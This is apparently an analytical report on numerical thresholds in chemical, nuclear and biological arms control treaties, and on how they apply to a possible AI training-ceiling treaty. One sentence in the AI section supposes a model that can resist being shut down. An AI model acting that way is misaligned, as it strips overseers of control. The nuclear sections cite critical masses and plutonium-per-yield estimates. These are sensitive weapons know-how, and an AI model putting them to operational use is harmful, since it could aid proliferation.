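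The decision told states to apply the limits at home "as soon as practicable", and the United States waited until July 2023 to lower its own limit for these chemicals from 30 percent to 10. The Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2023) explains that officials could go no lower because a 1998 law forbids routine reporting duties for mixtures below 10 percent. A plant in the United States with 30 tonnes of the 5 percent mixture would therefore still not have to declare it. In July 2025 the OPCW reported on how states were applying the decision in its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025).

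The delay probably did little damage. Schedule 2A contains only three chemicals, and the American government expected few, if any, new reports from its companies. It already controlled amiton and BZ as military goods, and PFIB is mainly a waste product. But the parties still found the number hard to agree on, and the low stakes may have removed the urgency. Leaving the figure open let the negotiators finish the treaty but left the parties without a common rule. A drafter who delegates a number should put an interim figure in the annex until the treaty body replaces it.

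### The limits of a list

Kelle argues that no list will ever be complete. The best evidence is the nerve agent that poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, in August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect. Germany asked the OPCW to help analyse the chemical, which combined features of two of the new entries but fell under neither.

He also finds the lists hard to use. Some entries name a single molecule, while others define families with no limit on the number of members, so nobody can print a full list of what the Schedules cover. A chemist can check whether a molecule fits a family's description, but many officials who apply the rules are not chemists. Software could do this for them, but the parties would first have to agree on how to test and approve it.

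Kelle would keep the Schedules and leave the Convention unamended, but he recommends that the parties reaffirm the purpose-based ban and make clear that it extends beyond wars between states. He also asks when they would be willing to use challenge inspections, which do not depend on the lists.

Kelle's own account of the Navalny case shows how hard it is to enforce the ban on the basis of purpose alone, because governments have to accuse a particular state and then find evidence of what it intended. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states put four questions to Russia under Article IX, the Convention's procedure for clarifying doubts about compliance. Russia sent back a long set of documents that, according to Kelle, did not answer the questions. The states did not request a challenge inspection, and Kelle doubts that one could have proved who was responsible.

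Lists allow routine inspections without anyone having to accuse a state of a violation. A plant manager knows whether a site made more than a tonne of a listed chemical last year, and an inspector can check the records. Asking a state to declare whether it has hostile intentions would not be useful. Inspectors normally have 96 hours to examine a Schedule 2 plant and take samples, so they need to know which substances to look for. After the parties listed the new agents, the OPCW added data on them to the reference database that its laboratories use to identify chemicals. The data help with poisoning investigations as well as factory inspections.

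The Convention's quantity thresholds still do little to prevent assassinations. A research laboratory may make up to 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year without declaring it, and a poisoner needs much less. Even with a perfect list in 2018, inspectors would have had little chance of preventing the Salisbury attack. The system works better against production on a military scale, because the rules for unlisted organic chemicals can bring a plant to the inspectors' attention even if its product is not on any Schedule.

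Kelle's criticism would be far more damaging if Article II had banned only the chemicals on the Schedules. States could then have legally stockpiled the agent used in Salisbury until 7 June 2020, and the agent used against Navalny even after that date.

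## Leaving quantities to an inspectorate: the Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA safeguards

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, leaves more to other documents than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. It has no annexes, and its articles specify no quantities of nuclear material. Article II forbids states without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them. Article III requires those states to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection measures of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their peaceful nuclear material. The IAEA and its member states set the quantities later, in texts they can change without amending the treaty.

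Under this arrangement, which is the precedent that Scher and colleagues cite, states have mostly not changed the numbers, even though the law makes it easy to do so.

### One kilogram of plutonium

The NPT covers plutonium held by a laboratory in a state without nuclear weapons, whether the amount is a gram, a kilogram or a tonne.

The next level below the treaty is a comprehensive safeguards agreement between the state and the IAEA. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, is the model for these agreements. It too applies to all nuclear material in peaceful use, apart from material still in mining or ore processing, but it also sets quantity limits for exemptions. At a state's request, the IAEA must exempt up to one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium, 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and 20 tonnes each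 of thorium and the most depleted uranium. The laboratory's kilogram could therefore leave safeguards if the state had no other exempted plutonium or enriched uranium.

The IAEA can raise these limits more easily than it can lower them. Its 35-state Board of Governors may specify greater amounts for all states, but the model agreement gives it no power to specify smaller ones. To lower a limit, the IAEA would have to amend its agreements one by one, with each state's consent.

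If the state doesn't ask for an exemption, the kilogram goes into its inventory, and the state must report any change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happens. Inspections depend on a unit called the effective kilogram. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kilograms at 20 percent count as four effective kilograms. The square reflects how much harder it is to make a bomb from less enriched uranium. With a beryllium reflector, the critical mass (the least material that can sustain a chain reaction) is about 400 kilograms at 20 percent enrichment and 28 kilograms at 90 percent (Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

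A site with no more than five effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year. For larger plants that handle plutonium, the yearly maximum in inspector-days is

30 × √E,

where E is the inventory or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. The maximum is never set below 450 days. A plant that processes 700 kilograms of plutonium a year can receive up to about 790 inspector-days, and one with four times as much can receive only twice as many. These caps protect states from excessive inspection, and they are in the agreement, where the IAEA cannot change them alone.

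The next layer consists of subsidiary arrangements, which set out how the safeguards agreement applies in a particular state. They specify which points routine inspectors may visit and how large a loss of material requires a special report from the state. The IAEA and the state can agree to change them without amending the safeguards agreement.

Finally, the IAEA Safeguards Glossary contains the figures that inspectors use for planning. By these figures, the laboratory has one eighth of a "significant quantity" of plutonium.

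### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

INFCIRC/153 gives the objective of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but it defines neither "timely" nor "significant". The IAEA gave the task of defining both terms to an advisory group of technical experts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) recounts that the group proposed figures in 1977 and carefully described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluation, not as requirements.

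A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that a bomb could be made, allowing for losses during manufacture. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) reports the values in the 2022 edition of the Glossary. The timeliness goals below come from the previous edition, as quoted by Cochran. The intervals can be longer if the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

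| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three months if irradiated |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | One month, or three months if irradiated |
| Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, or three months if irradiated |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | One year |

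The intervals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in irradiated fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

Heinonen (2017), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, explains that the quantity goal determines how much work inspectors must do to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity over an accounting period, usually a year. The timeliness goal determines how often they must check for a sudden diversion within that period. At a store with several significant quantities of separated plutonium, for example, they would normally aim to check the material every month.

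None of these figures defines a violation. A state may lawfully own tonnes of plutonium under safeguards, but diverting 100 grams to a weapons programme would break its agreement. A plant's accounts may also be eight kilograms short because of measurement errors. The Board can act if it finds the IAEA unable to verify that no diversion has occurred, and INFCIRC/153 sets no minimum quantity for that finding. In its safeguards statement for 2021, the IAEA describes its aim as confirming that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities.

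The planning figures still affect how closely inspectors watch a site, and they change abruptly at 20 percent enrichment. A significant quantity is about 375 kilograms of uranium just below that level and 125 kilograms at it. Cochran calculates that a state could enrich those 375 kilograms further and obtain three significant quantities of highly enriched uranium.

### The dispute over eight kilograms

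In August 1994 two analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, asked the IAEA to cut its figures about eightfold, to one kilogram of plutonium and three of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Their report, *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran and Paine, revised 1995), begins with the Nagasaki bomb, which contained 6.1 kilograms of plutonium and exploded with the force of 20 kilotons of TNT. Cochran and Paine estimate that the same design would still have yielded about one kiloton with three kilograms. In 1951 the United States got similar yields in tests of designs that used only one to two kilograms of plutonium.

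Their estimates for plutonium depend on the skill of the designer:

| Explosive yield | Low skill | Medium skill | High skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3 kg | 1.5 kg | 1 kg |
| 10 kilotons | 5 kg | 3 kg | 2 kg |
| 20 kilotons | 6 kg | 3.5 kg | 3 kg |

The IAEA had reasoned that only countries with nuclear weapons had the advanced techniques needed to make a bomb from much smaller amounts. Cochran and Paine reply that safeguards also apply to technically sophisticated countries such as Japan and Germany, and that much of the necessary knowledge is now public. They would set the figure below the minimum for a bomb, because a state could divert material from several sites. They also reject the allowance for manufacturing losses, since a state could recover much of the lost material.

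An example in their report shows how the size of the significant quantity could affect inspections. A fuel plant processes 700 kilograms of plutonium a year, and about 15 kilograms a year remain in its equipment, where the operator can measure them only to within 10 percent, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kilograms a year. With a significant quantity of eight kilograms, inspectors would become seriously concerned after about five years, but with one kilogram they would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out within the first year.

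The IAEA came close to conceding that its critics were right about the physics. Its spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its figures were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. He estimated that lower thresholds could easily double the $68 million that the IAEA spent on inspections each year. Bruno Pellaud, the head of safeguards, wrote to Cochran and Paine that repeated reviews had considered the mass and type of material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had found insufficient justification for a change. He added that inspectors had some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, including one of less than eight kilograms.

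Outside experts were divided. The physicist Richard Garwin favoured a reduction to four kilograms or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, doubted that terrorists could build a bomb with so little material and called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". An executive of a company that extracts plutonium from spent fuel accused the council of trying to shut down the reprocessing industry. The council did want plutonium out of commerce, but that does not affect whether a bomb can work with four kilograms.

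Cochran and Paine treated the significant quantity as an estimate of what a bomb needs, while the IAEA also treated it as a level of inspection that governments would pay for. The critics have the better case on what a bomb needs. The IAEA defines the quantity as the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded, so if a capable state can make one with four kilograms, the definition points to a lower figure. But a lower figure would not by itself have improved the measurements. Cochran later estimated that normal measurement discrepancies at a large reprocessing plant could hide the diversion of eight kilograms in about a month.

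An eightfold cut would also have conflicted with the numerical limits in INFCIRC/153. A site with four kilograms of plutonium would have held four of the new significant quantities, but the IAEA could have made only one routine inspection there a year, far too few to meet a one-month detection goal. A state could also still have had a full significant quantity exempted from safeguards. The planning figure was easy to change, but the full effect of the change would have depended on amending the individual agreements.

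Pellaud wrote in 1994 that the IAEA was studying changes to its significant quantities as part of a wider reform. The reform led to new inspection powers but left the quantities unchanged. They were still the same when the IAEA (2022) published its first new edition of the Glossary since 2001, citing many technological advances and a greater emphasis on assessing the state as a whole. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require inspecting about twice as often, and he describes any change as politically charged because the IAEA is chronically short of money. The United States Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses four kilograms for plutonium.

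### The annexes to the Additional Protocol

The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme led the Board to approve the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that accepts this supplementary agreement gives the IAEA more information and access. Annex I lists 15 activities that the state must declare, such as making tubes for uranium centrifuges. Annex II lists equipment and materials whose export it must report every three months.

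Both lists describe the technology of the 1990s, so the negotiators expected to update them. *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) traces how the negotiators chose the procedure. Some governments wanted changes to require the agreement of every party or the approval of the IAEA's General Conference, which includes all member states. Others feared that this would be too slow. Article 16.b contains the compromise that Belgium proposed. The Board may amend either annex on the advice of a working group of experts, and the change takes effect four months after the Board adopts it. Any IAEA member state may send an expert to the group, even if it is not on the Board. The new list then applies under every Additional Protocol without further consent from the states that accepted one.

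In the 26 years to 2023, nobody formally proposed using this procedure. Over the same period, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of governments that coordinates nuclear export controls, amended 13 times the list from which Annex II came.

The annexes now have gaps. *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2023) describes a study of 38 technologies by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, which presented 12 as case studies. Annex II covers the traditional chemical method of extracting plutonium from spent fuel but omits electrorefiners, which some newer methods use. Its entry on reactor coolant pumps refers to an American industrial standard that has since changed, so exporters may report too many pumps or too few. The annex also exempts reactors that can produce no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year, and the Center asks whether that exemption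 is still sensible.

It is harder to say how much harm these gaps have done. The annexes require reports but do not control trade, so listing an item would not make its sale unlawful. Goodman and Stern note suggestions that the IAEA's staff should explain what an update would achieve. Governments would want to know this before reopening the lists.

### Where change happened

Article III.2 of the NPT requires safeguards when a state exports nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process or produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons. The Zangger Committee, a group of NPT parties, drew up a list to give this requirement practical meaning. The IAEA also ran a voluntary reporting scheme for such exports before the Additional Protocol existed.

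| Number or list | Who can change it | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantities | The IAEA, in practice with its members' support | None since the first Glossary in 1980 |
| Annexes to the Additional Protocol | The Board, on expert advice | None from 1997 to 2023 |
| List for voluntary reporting | The Board | Two, in 1994 and 1996 |
| Zangger Committee list | The committee's members | 14 from 1974 to 2020 |
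| Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines | The group's members | 14 from 1978 to 2019 |

The exporters' lists changed most often, although they are not part of any treaty. The governments that revise them run their own export controls, so they have a practical reason to keep the lists current. A supplier whose rivals use an older list may also lose sales. Nobody has a comparable reason to update the annexes, because updates would mainly benefit the IAEA's analysts, while each government would have to change its own reporting rules. The incentive to tighten the significant quantities is weaker still, because the governments that would have to support a stricter figure would also pay for the extra inspections.

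Disuse has made the annex procedure harder to start. Goodman and Stern observe that governments now see the "simplified" process as a significant hurdle. Mayhew worries that invoking it could become a political act, and recommends regular reviews to prevent this. He points to an IAEA committee that tried to strengthen safeguards between 2005 and 2007 and failed partly because it was politicized from the start. A fixed review date would help, because no government would have to single itself out by asking for a review. It would help much less with a number like the significant quantity, because the obstacle to changing that number is money.

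The small quantities protocol has changed slowly because each state must agree to the change separately. The protocol suspends most safeguards duties for states that have very little nuclear material. It uses the exemption limits of INFCIRC/153, including the kilogram of plutonium, to decide which states qualify. The Board adopted a stricter standard text in September 2005, but the old one stayed in force for each state until that state accepted the new one. Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, 核物質管理センター (2022), counted 63 states with the new text and 31 with the old one in June 2020. The Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) puts the number with the new text at 78 by September 2023. A change to an annex under Article 16.b of the Additional Protocol would have taken effect for every party in four months.

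### What delegation requires

The NPT can leave quantities to the IAEA because its ban does not depend on them. If the treaty had banned only diversions of eight kilograms of plutonium or more, a state could have diverted seven without breaking it, and the 1994 dispute would have been about what was legal. Because the ban has no such threshold, the dispute was about how thoroughly to inspect, and the parties could leave it unresolved for decades without changing anyone's obligations.

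Delegation also requires a technical body that states trust. *IAEA Safeguards*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, emphasises that the process behind the agency's conclusions must be impartial and technically sound if confidence in it is to last, especially when those conclusions are about a whole state.

The 1994 dispute put that confidence at some risk because the IAEA published a figure that its own spokesman considered too high. It could instead have published two figures, one for the least plutonium a capable state would need for a bomb and one for the amount inspectors could plan around within their budget. Governments would then have seen how much risk they were accepting to save money.

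A governing board should choose how much risk to accept, because experts have no authority to decide what states should spend or tolerate. Under Article 16.b, the experts advise and the Board decides whether to adopt the change.

States give up some control under this arrangement. Under INFCIRC/153, if the Board adds a substance to the materials that count as nuclear, the addition binds a state under its agreement only when that state accepts it. Under Article 16.b of the Model Additional Protocol, however, a state outside the Board can send an expert to argue against a new entry, but it has no vote on the final decision and must start reporting four months later. That is a modest concession for a reporting duty, but states would find the same procedure much harder to accept for a limit on what they may own or build.

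Delegating the figures also makes it harder for governments to see whether inspectors meet them. INFCIRC/153 bars the IAEA from publishing most of what it learns, and even summaries of a state's nuclear material need a Board decision and the consent of the states concerned. Cochran reported in 2005 that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than the timeliness goals implied. Governments have since received less information for checking this. In a 2017 analysis published by the Washington think tank FDD, Heinonen objects that the IAEA's annual implementation report no longer shows whether inspectors met their quantity and timeliness goals. In 2010, the report also stopped covering the agency's performance in verifying plutonium and highly enriched uranium. A treaty that delegates its inspection figures could require the inspectorate to report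 every year, at least to the parties, how often it met them.

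## Banning by purpose without numbers: the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has no numerical limits and no inspectorate that could set them. It entered into force on 26 March 1975 and has 190 parties, according to NTI. It relies solely on a ban by purpose, known as the general purpose criterion. The later Chemical Weapons Convention combined such a ban with lists and quantities. The biological treaty's history shows that a ban by purpose keeps up well with science but is hard to enforce.

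### The wording of Article I

Article I, as reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), forbids states to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Its second paragraph also bans weapons, delivery systems and other equipment built for spreading these agents and toxins in war or with any other hostile aim.

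A state can fail the test on type or on quantity. A vaccine laboratory may need a few grams of anthrax bacteria, but its government could hardly justify a tonne. It might also struggle to justify a few grams if the laboratory had dried and milled them into a powder that people could inhale. Because the article requires a justification, a state cannot satisfy it just by declaring good intentions. And because the article sets no numerical limit, nobody can keep a stockpile just below one, as NVIDIA did when it designed chips for China to fall just under US export limits.

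The drawback of banning by purpose is that governments can disagree in good faith about what counts as justified, especially in defensive research. Reports in September 2001 revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how it worked. The American government considered this work defensive and therefore lawful, but some arms control experts thought it broke the second paragraph of Article I.

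Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons. According to a historical note by BWPP, a project that reports on the treaty's meetings, the British drafts of 1969 and 1970 banned use explicitly, but the joint American and Soviet draft of 1971 did not. Part of the reasoning was that a state must possess a weapon before it can use one, so the ban on possession already covers use.

### Understandings instead of amendments

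Diplomats wrote Article I in 1971, before the first experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. It has needed no amendment because the parties record how they understand it at review conferences, held about every five years. In 2006, the sixth conference declared that Article I covers all "naturally or artificially created or altered" agents and toxins, and their components. A virus assembled from synthetic DNA therefore falls under the ban if it has no peaceful justification.

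The same reading extends to viruses designed with AI. At a meeting of the parties in August 2026, the chairman, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, drew attention to recent reports of such viruses and worried about the treaty's ability to prevent misuse, according to Richard Guthrie's daily reports for CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The ban applied to these viruses without anyone having to add them to a list, whereas adding the Novichok agents to the chemical schedules took 600 days.

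Amending the Convention would have been riskier than reaching an understanding at a review conference. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it, but it binds only those that do. A new definition of a biological weapon could therefore leave parties bound by different bans. A review conference avoids this because it works by consensus, and its understandings can guide interpretation under the Vienna Convention rules on later agreements.

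With this method, states can only interpret the existing text. A conference can agree that "biological agents" include synthetic ones, but it cannot turn Article I into a duty to declare laboratories or admit inspectors.

### Nothing to declare, nothing to count

Article I lists no substances or quantities that an inspector could check at a vaccine factory. The same microbe and fermenter can make a vaccine one day and a weapon the next, according to the record of a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives (2001). An accuser has to prove what the owner intends, usually without access to the building.

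The Soviet Union took advantage of this. It was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text, yet it expanded a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, partly under cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat until President Yeltsin acknowledged the military cause in 1992. NTI writes that the programme "supposedly" closed that year.

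This failure arose because other governments had no right to inspect, not because the wording was vague. The Soviet Union had prepared to make anthrax by the tonne, which Article I prohibits on any reading, so a numerical limit would not have made the violation any clearer. Britain had proposed a complaint and investigation procedure in 1969, but the final treaty sends complaints to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Lists and quantities would have helped mainly by giving inspectors something to check, and only if the treaty had also provided for inspectors.

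Most governments have apparently kept to the ban without inspections. Guthrie credits the Convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators feared. That is plausible, though biological weapons are unpredictable, and many armies may not have wanted them anyway.

### The draft protocol

From 1995 to 2001 the parties tried to add a legally binding protocol with declarations and visits. The mandate of the negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, was to develop measures that would apply to "all relevant facilities and activities" and yet be "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). These demands were hard to reconcile because almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be relevant.

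The BWC Ad Hoc Group worked from a "rolling text", with square brackets around anything still in dispute. A 1997 version had the agent lists, the equipment and the thresholds in Article III, all in brackets. In a later draft (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1999), the lists were in Annex A. In March 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, replaced the disputed passages with compromises. His "composite text" had 30 articles, three annexes and nine appendices. Pearson, Dando and Sims, who supported the protocol, analysed it in *The Composite Protocol Text* (2001).

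| List or number | Place in the composite text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and toxins | Annex A | A facility must be declared if it works with a listed agent in specified ways. |
| Equipment | Annex A | Declarations must cover it, and investigators can use the list at a facility. |
| 100 square metres of working area | Article 4 | Smaller high-containment laboratories need no declaration under that heading. |
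| Ranges for quantities of biological material | Article 3, with a form in Appendix C | Biodefence facilities report roughly how much they held in the previous year. |
| 120 visits a year | Article 6 | No more visits than this may take place worldwide. |

The agent list came from detailed bargaining. It included one species of *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects livestock and people, but not another. It also named six animal diseases and eight plant diseases. A facility with a listed agent had to be declared only if it combined the agent with certain kinds of production, genetic engineering or work with aerosols. Similarly, a high-containment laboratory above 100 square metres had to be declared only if it had made vaccines or certain other products, or had genetically modified a listed agent.

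Quantities had a much smaller role than in the Chemical Weapons Convention. They served only to make biodefence programmes more transparent, and states could report them as ranges. This makes biological sense because a culture that doubles every hour can grow from one gram to about a tonne in 20 hours, given enough nutrients and a large enough fermenter. A limit on stocks would therefore be a poor guide to how much a state could have by the end of the week, and equipment and floor space are better ones.

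The text had different rules for changing different provisions. Article 3 contained the procedure for revising the agent list and the criteria that the protocol's Executive Council had to consider. Review conferences could revise the total of 120 visits and their division, although these numbers were in an article. Between 60 and 90 of the visits were to go to randomly chosen declared facilities. No state could receive more than seven random visits a year, and no facility more than three in five years.

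The protocol also provided for investigations of suspected violations. An investigation of a particular facility needed approval from a simple majority of the Executive Council members present and voting. If a state reported an attack on its own territory, the investigation would go ahead unless three quarters voted against it.

### Whether lists would narrow the ban

Some governments feared that any list would weaken Article I. If a protocol required states to declare any stock of more than five kilograms of a listed bacterium, for example, a state with four kilograms could claim that the parties had accepted that amount as harmless. A state with an unlisted organism could claim that nobody had thought it a weapon. Neither claim would be legally sound, but each would make an accusation harder to press.

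A footnote to a 1999 draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group records a dispute over defining the terms of Article I. One view was that definitions would in effect amend the Convention without following the amendment procedure in Article XI. The other was that definitions were indispensable for verification and would not amend the Convention.

Tóth's text protected the ban in three places. Article 1 restricted all definitions and criteria to the protocol's own measures. Article 2 copied its definition of biological weapons from the Convention. Article 3 stated that the agent list was not exhaustive and that unlisted agents could also be relevant. Pearson and colleagues concluded that none of the definitions amended the Convention. Their reading is legally convincing, and a drafter who adds numbers to a general ban should copy all three safeguards. A government could still cite the list in its own defence,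 but the other parties would have a clear answer.

### Why the United States rejected the text

When the last negotiating session opened in July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported the composite text as the basis for a decision, according to *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002). On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the United States would be "unable to support the current text, even with changes", the Arms Control Association reported. The session ended without an agreed report on its work.

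*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) argues against using the chemical treaty as a model. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants, which need recognisable equipment because the substances are toxic and corrosive. States can declare all these plants, and an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. In biology, the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and they kept changing. A protocol could cover only a nearly random sample of them, and visitors would go to only a random sample of those. Most visits would also go to countries with large biological industries, which were the least likely to be hiding weapons.

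The visit limits support his arithmetic, because at seven random visits a year, inspectors would need more than 140 years to see 1,000 facilities in one country. But the negotiators never meant inspectors to visit every facility. They wanted declarations, visits and investigations to make a government less confident that it could hide a programme. A small chance of discovery can have that effect if the consequences would be serious.

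Mahley also objected to the thresholds. The exemptions would let a violator do significant work in a laboratory it did not have to declare, but removing them would expose more of the American biodefence programme, the largest that any participant had described. No threshold could have satisfied both concerns. He also feared for trade secrets, since even the layout of a production line can reveal a company's costs.

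Two weeks earlier, Mahley had briefed a House subcommittee on the negotiations (Mahley 2001, *The Biological Weapons Convention*). James Leonard, a retired ambassador, told the same hearing that the protocol was clearly imperfect but would still serve American interests and improve security. Mahley was probably right that the protocol could not have verified compliance. But his government had compared it with a reliable inspection system, which was not available, and the actual alternative has been 25 years without binding verification.

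The protocol might have failed even with American support. Mahley quoted a demand that states end their separate export controls, at least towards one another, once the protocol was in force. The United States and other exporters were unlikely to accept that.

### The Working Group, 2022 to 2026

The 2022 review conference ended a long deadlock by creating a Working Group on strengthening the Convention. The group's seven topics include verification, scientific developments and the treaty's institutions. The group decides by consensus, and its draft report is a package of decisions for the next review conference, in 2027.

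On verification, the draft proposes another working group, open to all parties, to discuss possible measures. Even this proposal has been difficult to agree on. At the August 2026 session, the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" arrangements, and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all parties. By the last day, delegates had agreed on almost all the sub-paragraphs about what the discussions might cover, with a compromise that borrowed language from Article I. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) did not change the old Ad Hoc Group's mandate, so in principle the parties could still return to it.

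The plan for scientific review is further along. Its design drew on the chemical treaty's Scientific Advisory Board, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). Experts would serve as individuals, temporary groups could study particular subjects, and a Review Group would report to the parties every year. These reports could help a review conference reach an understanding sooner but would not change any party's obligations.

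The negotiations have no outcome yet, and the final session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026. After the August session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 percent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). However, agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if the whole report fails. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and disputes over trade restrictions and the role of consensus remained open.

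Even complete success in December would only create a forum in which states could begin to discuss an agent list, a facility threshold and inspections.

### A purpose test for AI

An AI treaty could forbid states to train or keep systems whose type or capabilities have no peaceful justification. This would cover a government that trains a model specifically to design pathogens or to shut down another country's power grid. But most developers of powerful models have ordinary commercial or scientific purposes. Scher and colleagues worry about a system that nobody can control, whatever its developer wanted, so they define superintelligence by what it could do.

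In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had modified mousepox, a virus harmless to people, in an attempt to make mice infertile. The altered virus unexpectedly killed mice, including many that had been vaccinated. Article I did not forbid the work because its purpose was peaceful, although the method might help someone make a human virus deadlier. The problem is larger with AI. The mousepox researchers knew which virus they were starting with, but the developer of a large AI model often learns what the model can do only after training, when it is too late for a ban on training to help.

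The word "retain" in Article I offers a partial remedy. Under an AI treaty with the same wording, an owner who kept a model after tests showed it had a forbidden capability would break the treaty, even if the training had been lawful. This rule works only if the test is reliable and the owner reports the result. It also comes too late if someone has already copied the model, or if the model can resist being shut down.

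A drafter could replace the purpose test with a risk test, and forbid training unless the developer can show in advance that the result will be safe. This fits the danger better, but someone would have to judge each case. No treaty body could examine every small model, so the treaty body would need a threshold, probably in FLOP, to decide which runs to examine.

Other parts of Article I transfer more easily to an AI treaty. The article covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production". An AI treaty could likewise ban a dangerous system whether the developer used one large training run, distillation or heavy inference. The parties would then have a legal basis for acting against methods that a FLOP limit does not cover, though inspectors would still have to detect their use.

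The quantity test could also help with chips. If a company says it needs 20,000 H100-equivalents for weather forecasting, experts can estimate whether a few hundred would be enough. A large excess would justify questions, but it would not prove a violation, since the company may have bought too many. A stock that matches the stated purpose is less informative, because the same chips can run forecasts and train models on the same day.

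Large AI training runs currently resemble the chemical industry as Mahley described it, with few suppliers and facilities that are hard to disguise. Once efficiency gains shrink those facilities, inspectors will face the problem he described in biology. A ban by purpose would still be legally valid, but the parties would have as little means of checking compliance as the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had in 1975.

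## Drafting the procedure for changing a threshold

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have never had to amend Article I, partly because it contains no number. The parties to an AI treaty with a training ceiling will probably need to change the ceiling within a year or two. The treaty's drafter has to decide who may propose a change, who gives technical advice, who votes and by what majority, whether silence counts as consent, whether a state may opt out, when the change takes effect, and which provisions the deciding body may not change.

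Treaties on the ozone layer, shipping and nuclear tests settle these points in different ways. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *Article 2*, from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), lets the parties vote to adjust the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the result binds all of them. To add a new chemical, they must amend the protocol under its parent convention's rules, in UNEP's *Article 9*, and the amendment binds only the parties that ratify it.

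The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, relies on tacit acceptance. The main example is SOLAS, the 1974 convention on safety at sea, whose amendment article appears in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. The simplified procedure in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, has almost the same steps and deadlines as the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The CTBT text is in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996).

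| Procedure | Voting rule | Time | Effect on dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | Consensus, or else two thirds, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others | Six months' notice before the vote, six months from notification to effect | It binds them. |
| Montreal amendment | Consensus, or else two thirds, then ratification by two thirds of the parties | Six months' notice, then no deadline for ratification | It binds them only if they ratify. |
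| SOLAS technical amendment | Two thirds in committee, unless more than a third of governments, or those with half the world's tonnage, then object | Six months' notice, normally two years for objections (at least one), six months to effect | It does not bind those that object. |
| CTBT simplified change | No objection to the Executive Council's recommendation, or else consensus or two thirds in the Conference | 360 days if nobody objects | It binds them. |
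| CTBT amendment | A majority of all parties with none against, then ratification by every state that voted yes | No deadline for ratification | One "no" vote blocks it, but it binds those that abstain. |

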